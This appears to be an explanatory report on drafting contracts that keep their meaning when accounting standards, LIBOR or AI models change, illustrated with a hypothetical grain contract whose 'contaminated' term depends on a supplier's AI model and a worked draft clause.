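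A company that borrows from a bank usually promises to stay within certain financial limits, such as keeping its debt below four times its yearly earnings. These promises are called covenants. If the company breaks one, the lender gains more control over it, even if the company has made every payment on time. The meanings of "debt" and "earnings" depend on accounting standards, and *The Treatment of Accounting Changes in Covenants and Debt Contracting Efficiency* (Zhu, 2020) reports that the American standard-setter issued almost 17 changes a year between 2009 and 2018.

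Lenders and borrowers can deal with these changes in three ways. A frozen clause applies the standards in force at signing for the life of the loan. A floating clause applies the standards in force when the calculation is made, so the meaning of the terms changes with the standards. A frozen-on-request clause works like a floating one until either side objects to a change, and the old standard then continues to apply.

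A change in lease accounting shows what a floating clause can do. Under the old international standards, a company that rented its shops on ordinary leases recorded the rent as an expense and recorded no debt. From 1 January 2019, IFRS 16 required it to record future rent as debt. Most of the rent also stopped counting as an operating expense, which raised EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), the measure of earnings in most covenants. *Latest in European Leveraged Finance*, a bulletin from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, cites an estimate by the accountants PwC that debt would rise by about 22% on average and EBITDA by 13%. For retailers, the median rise in debt was 98%, and EBITDA rose by up to 41%.

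Suppose a company owes $380 million, has an EBITDA of $100 million and has promised to keep its debt to no more than four times EBITDA. The table applies PwC's estimates to this company, using the largest rise in EBITDA for the retailer.

| | Old standard | New standard, average company | New standard, retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ($ million) | 380 | 464 | 752 |
| EBITDA ($ million) | 100 | 113 | 141 |
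| Debt divided by EBITDA | 3.8 | 4.1 | 5.3 |

Under a floating clause, the company breaks its promise on New Year's Day without borrowing anything or losing a customer. At the average rates, this would happen to any company whose ratio was above about 3.7. Under a frozen clause, the ratio stays at 3.8.

The American version of the change was milder because it classes ordinary lease liabilities as operating liabilities, not debt. According to Moss Adams' *How Will the New Lease Accounting Standard Impact Loan Covenants?*, the standard-setter therefore expected little effect on covenants, especially as many contracts had frozen or partly frozen clauses. But some loans define "Debt" to include all liabilities under the accounting standards, and Reinhart's *Got Leases?* warned that this wording would bring the leases in anyway. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a study of American loan contracts by Gordon,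 Wang and Zhao, found that more than 90% kept these leases out of "debt". A drafter who can foresee a particular change can name the affected item instead of relying on a general clause.

Freezing the standards means that the company has to keep a second set of accounts, the gap between its published figures and its covenant figures can grow with every change, and the lender gets no benefit from better standards. Cleary Gottlieb also describes "cherry-picking" clauses, which let a borrower adopt the changes that help it and ignore the rest. A grain supplier with such a clause could use whichever reading of "contaminated" was cheaper at the time.

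*Contracting on GAAP Changes* (Christensen and Nikolaev, 2017) found that between 1994 and 2012, American loan contracts increasingly excluded accounting changes from covenant tests. Frozen-on-request clauses have since become the most common kind. In Zhu's collection of 18,923 contracts, their share rose from 7.4% in 1996 to 66.5% in 2017.

There is some evidence that frozen-on-request clauses work. *Treatment of Accounting Changes and Covenant Violation Errors* (Zhu, 2024) reports that they reduced both false alarms and missed warnings, after adjusting for the kinds of borrower that choose them. Zhu counted a false alarm when a company broke a covenant although its shares had beaten the market for two quarters or its credit rating had risen in the previous year, and measured missed warnings by the number of months between a sharp fall in the share price and the next broken covenant. In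 the 2020 version of the paper, however, the advantage on false alarms disappeared during the financial crisis, and also when borrower and lender wanted opposite things from an accounting change.

That exception matters for the grain agreement because the supplier and the buyer nearly always want opposite things from a new threshold. Also, accounting changes come from an independent board, whereas the supplier chooses its own model. The grain parties should therefore keep the old reading until both accept a new one, rather than let the new reading apply until someone objects.

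They can still copy part of a frozen-on-request clause that Zhu reproduces from a 2016 loan to Abbott Laboratories. Under that clause, if either side asks, both must negotiate in good faith to preserve the covenant's original intent. The old standard applies until they agree, and the borrower must show the calculation under both standards. The grain supplier could similarly run both models on the same batches and give the buyer both lists.

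### Replacing LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was supposed to measure the interest rate at which large banks could borrow without collateral, based on figures that a panel of banks submitted every day. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, banks did much less of this borrowing, so the figures rested on few real transactions, and some banks had manipulated their submissions. Most versions of LIBOR ended after 2021, and the main dollar versions after June 2023. The Federal Reserve Board's *Regulations Implementing the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act* (2023) puts the value of contracts that used LIBOR at more than $200 trillion. Without a fallback, a loan at "LIBOR plus 2%" would have had no interest rate.

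The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body, wrote a standard fallback. New derivatives that used its definitions would include the fallback from 25 January 2021, and firms could add it to old contracts by signing a protocol (ISDA, 2020). Signing amended all of a firm's old contracts with every other signatory at once (Jones Day, 2020), so a firm couldn't choose which ones to amend. By February 2026, ISDA listed 16,355 parties to the protocol, which makes almost 134 million possible pairs, far too many to negotiate one at a time.

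ISDA's *New IBOR Fallbacks Take Effect for Derivatives* lists two triggers for the fallback, the permanent end of the rate and a finding by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority that LIBOR no longer represented its market. The second trigger was necessary because a rate can keep its name after it stops measuring the same thing. The authority required the publication of "synthetic" versions of LIBOR for some old contracts, while stating that they were not representative. A hosted model can also keep its name while its behaviour changes, so a grain agreement needs a trigger based on test results as well as one based on version names.

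For dollar contracts, the replacement was SOFR, the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US Treasury securities. SOFR doesn't include the risk that a bank will fail, so it is usually lower than LIBOR. Replacing one with the other would have made every borrower better off at the lender's expense. The fallback therefore added a fixed amount, which HSBC's *ISDA IBOR Fallbacks* describes as a five-year median:

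fallback rate = SOFR compounded over the period + median past gap between LIBOR and compounded SOFR

The gap was fixed for all 35 versions of LIBOR on 5 March 2021, when the authority announced their end. ISDA (2021) confirmed the date the same day. If the median gap was 0.25 percentage points and SOFR later compounds to 3%, the borrower pays 3.25%. On a $100 million loan, leaving out the adjustment would move $250,000 a year from the lender to the borrower.

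A five-year median is hard to manipulate, and a few weeks of panic barely change it. But it preserves only the typical past difference between LIBOR and SOFR. In a new banking crisis, LIBOR would have risen faster than SOFR, and the fixed adjustment doesn't account for that wider gap.

Some old contracts had no workable fallback and no practical way to add one. Congress dealt with these in 2022, partly to prevent lawsuits, and the result for each contract depended on its existing clause.

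| Fallback clause in the contract | Rate after June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Names a specific replacement that doesn't depend on LIBOR | The named replacement |
| None, or one that depends on LIBOR or on asking banks for quotes | A rate chosen by the Federal Reserve Board, based on SOFR plus an adjustment |
| Lets a particular person choose the replacement | That person's choice, or the Board's rate if they don't choose in time |

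Anyone who chose the Board's rate was protected from most legal claims over that choice. For derivatives, the Board adopted the rate in ISDA's protocol, as Davis Polk's *Federal Reserve Board adopts final rule implementing Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act* explains.

Many old contracts (second row of the table) required the parties to use the last published LIBOR or to ask banks for the figures that had made up LIBOR, so the fallback depended on the rate that had failed. A grain agreement would have the same fault if it let the supplier's current model settle disputes about that model. Congress stepped in on LIBOR because a vast number of contracts had the same gap, and it is unlikely to do the same for two grain companies.

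### Fixing the old meaning

The grain parties can preserve what their terms meant at signing with a set of recorded cases (an anchor set), a statement of purpose or a copy of the old model. The anchor set is the hardest to dispute because it contains the parties' own verdicts. But storing and retesting it costs money, and its verdicts may not settle new kinds of cases.

A statement of purpose helps with new cases. If the parties write that the duty exists to keep harmful grain out of flour, a judge has a reason to include a hazard that the test batches didn't contain. But either side can use a broad purpose to its own advantage. The supplier could say a batch with 9 units of toxin is harmless, and the buyer could demand quarantine for anything suspicious. The parties can limit this by using the purpose only for cases that the recorded verdicts don't settle.

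A retained copy of the old model can judge any new batch, including one that nobody foresaw at signing. It also keeps the old model's mistakes, and somebody has to pay to run it. If the supplier rents the model from a provider, it may have no right to keep a copy. Pinning a version by name is cheaper but lasts only as long as the provider offers that version, and the model's behaviour could still change under the same name. Parties that can't keep a copy need a fallback that works without one.

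### Notice, and a gate before the update

Advance notice takes little effort and gives the buyer a chance to object before the grain moves. It also makes the buyer's later silence easier to interpret. A provider may change a hosted model without telling the supplier, so the supplier's duty to give notice has to cover changes it discovers as well as those it plans. The notice should also name the model, because if both parties use the same one, an update could make both lose the old meaning of their terms at the same time. Reid and colleagues point out that firms may rely on the same commercial model without knowing it unless their agreement requires disclosure.

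Recertification replaces an argument about meaning with a count, but the result depends on how strict the threshold is and whether the supplier tests the same model it uses for ordinary grain.

*Test Before You Deploy*, a proposal from April 2026, describes how a firm could hold back an update until it passes the firm's tests. The firm first writes "production contracts", which are measurable requirements for the model's behaviour, not legal documents. It groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause and scores each group separately. A "compatibility gate" then blocks the update for review if any group scores below its threshold. For a model that writes database code, the paper suggests requiring perfect formatting, no security violations and a pass rate above 95% for complex code.

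Scoring each group separately is the right idea for agreed terms, because the grain update looked harmless only when measured across all 1,000 batches. But there is little evidence that such gates work. The trial used 25 prompts and seven Claude models, with three to five runs of each prompt. Database and login code stayed stable between models, while results for tasks that required structured output changed more. One database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day, which either a silent update or random variation could explain. The researchers chose their thresholds by intuition and did not establish how many runs a reliable test needs.

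A gate also can't stop a change that the provider makes under the same model name, because the firm is already using the new version when it runs the test. Testing therefore has to continue between announced updates. In the proposal, the firm that uses the model also sets the thresholds and runs the tests. The grain parties would need to agree on the thresholds at signing and have someone independent run the tests.

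### What applies during a dispute

Grain keeps arriving during a dispute over what "contaminated" means, so some reading of the term has to apply in the meantime. Keeping the old reading removes most of the profit from starting a dispute, but it lets a stubborn buyer delay the switch to a better model. Another option is to quarantine any batch that either model flags as contaminated. Reid and colleagues note that once an agent's action takes effect across an organisational boundary, the agent's owner can't reverse it alone. Quarantine is therefore safer, because stored grain can still be released later, whereas flour can't be recalled once people have eaten it. However, the supplier pays for the storage, and the buyer has little reason to settle quickly unless it has to share the cost after a few weeks.

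Reid and colleagues recommend that agreements specify in advance whose reading is authoritative, so that neither side can insist its own agent was right. An AI adjudicator could rule on every batch within seconds. But its model can change too, so the parties should fix its version and instructions, test it on the anchor set before each dispute, and choose one from a developer that supplies neither party. A laboratory is slower and costs more per batch, but it measures the grain itself and is less likely to change its method suddenly.

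Software can enforce some decisions directly. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* describes a checkpoint called an Airlock, run by a third party that both sides trust, which checks a proof before carrying out each of an agent's actions. The guarantee holds even if the agent is malicious, because the checkpoint doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. For the grain parties, it could refuse to release a batch without a laboratory certificate. The paper develops the method only for one agent under one contract, and the checkpoint can't verify that the laboratory measured the right thing.

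### Settled cases, renegotiation and exit

Grandfathering lets both firms close their books on past deliveries, provided that it covers only payments and not old judgments about safety.

Renegotiation lets the parties benefit from a better model, but it also lets the stronger party demand concessions. Having agents do the bargaining adds another risk, because Wyse and colleagues found that language-model agents perform poorly in asymmetric settings, and a supplier that controls the model has a clear advantage over a buyer that depends on it. A person at each firm should therefore approve any new meaning.

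A right to leave limits what either side can demand, but only if the other side can afford to leave. The buyer that built a mill beside the supplier's silos would lose $40,000 a year by going elsewhere. If it leaves because of the supplier's update, it may need compensation, or at least time to find other grain.

### A draft clause for "contaminated"

The following invented clause combines these choices. Its "signing models" are the models the supplier and the buyer used on the day they signed.

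1. This clause covers wheat. "Contaminated" means carrying enough mould toxin to be unsafe as flour, as the signing models applied the word on 1 November 2026. Its purpose is to keep harmful grain out of flour.
2. An independent laboratory keeps samples, model inputs and verdicts for the 1,000 batches tested that day. It also keeps 115 other batches that both signing models called contaminated, and shows them to neither firm.
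3. The supplier's signing model decides which batches go into quarantine. The laboratory keeps a working copy.
4. The supplier gives 30 days' notice before it changes the model, its instructions or its inputs. It reports an unplanned change within two days of discovering it.
5. A changed model may take over only after the laboratory has tested it. It must recognise at least 171 of the 175 contaminated batches and call no more than 8 of the 940 clean ones contaminated.
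6. Until a changed model passes, the supplier's signing model decides. If that model can't run, the buyer's signing model decides. If neither can run, the laboratory measures every batch.
7. The laboratory also runs a signing model on one batch in ten, chosen at random. If its verdict differs from the supplier's, either firm may ask for a fumonisin measurement. A reading above 7 units means that the batch is contaminated. The batch stays in quarantine until the result arrives.
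8. The supplier pays to quarantine contaminated batches. It also pays the buyer $5,000 for each contaminated batch that the random check finds among grain marked for release. The firms share the laboratory's other fees.
9. A new meaning doesn't reopen payment for batches the buyer has already accepted. Either firm may still withdraw a batch from sale if new evidence shows that it is dangerous.
10. A new meaning takes effect when a named person at each firm signs it. If a changed model fails its test and the firms reach no agreement within 60 days, either may leave after the current harvest.
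11. This clause ends on 31 October 2029 but still applies to batches delivered before then.

The numbers come from the earlier examples. With four losses among 175 contaminated batches, the Wilson upper bound on the loss rate stays below 5%. A limit of 7 units covers all 60 contaminated batches from signing. If one batch in ten is checked, a $5,000 charge cancels, on average, the $500 that the supplier saves by releasing a contaminated batch.

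### Running the update through the clause

In March 2027, the supplier gives notice of the new model, and the laboratory tests it. The model misses 20 of the 60 contaminated batches from signing. If it misses the hidden batches at the same rate, it will miss about 38 more, for a total of about 58 of the 175. The clause allows four. The model passes the other half of the test, because it adds only 5 of the 940 clean batches, but it has to pass both halves, so the update fails.

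The supplier therefore keeps using its signing model, though it can use the new model for prices and deliveries. The 20 disputed batches remain in quarantine at the supplier's expense. At $500 per batch, the quarantine costs $10,000, which the supplier accepted when it signed.

The supplier may then try to repair the model. In the earlier diagnosis, 4 of the 20 verdicts varied at random, 9 came from misread evidence and 7 from a higher threshold. Suppose repeated runs and toxin readings fix the first two groups, 13 verdicts in all. The model still loses 7 of the original 60 and, at that rate, about 13 of the hidden ones, for a total of 20 out of 175, so it fails again. The supplier can restore the old threshold or offer the buyer a lower price for accepting grain with readings up to 10 units.

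Suppose the provider changes the model silently and the supplier doesn't notice. Over the next 1,000 batches, the random check has an 88% chance, the same as the earlier 100-batch audit, of including at least one of the 20 that the old model would have quarantined. If it does, the laboratory will see that the verdicts differ and can retest its stored samples to find the rest. The supplier pays to return the batches to quarantine, plus $5,000 for each contaminated batch that the random check found. The draft doesn't specify who pays for a recall if some batches have already become flour, and the firms would do well to add that.

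The clause ends after three years because the recorded batches become less representative with every harvest. A firm end date also weakens any later argument that the parties meant "contaminated", as a generic term, to evolve. To continue, the parties have to test new batches and sign a new clause. If the old clause ends before they do, "contaminated" has no agreed meaning for new deliveries, so they should start well before October 2029.

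### A failure the clause does not prevent

Suppose that in 2028 a new mould spreads through the region and produces a toxin that neither signing model can recognise. By then the supplier has a better model, which has passed the laboratory's test. It detects the new toxin in 30 of the next 1,000 batches and quarantines all 30.

The random check includes about three of them. The signing model labels these clean, so the verdicts differ, and the supplier, which is paying for storage, asks for a measurement. The laboratory finds almost no fumonisin and releases the batches. The supplier then argues that the other 27 should be released too, since the signing model would also have labeled them clean. Clause 1 supports this argument because it ties the word to the signing models' use of it. Releasing all 30 saves the supplier $15,000, but the buyer mills dangerous grain that the new model had correctly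 identified.

The buyer can appeal to the stated purpose, or to food-safety law if regulators have acted, but either appeal may take longer than milling the grain. Better enforcement wouldn't help because, as *Proof-Carrying Contracts* acknowledges, enforcing an agreement can't correct a mistake in its terms. An Airlock would release these batches as reliably as it blocked others.

The parties could let the laboratory test for any toxin that a food-safety regulator lists as harmful. This would protect the buyer only after the regulator had listed the new toxin. It would also make the supplier responsible for hazards that nobody can price in 2026, so the supplier would probably want a higher price for its grain or a limit on how many extra batches it has to quarantine.
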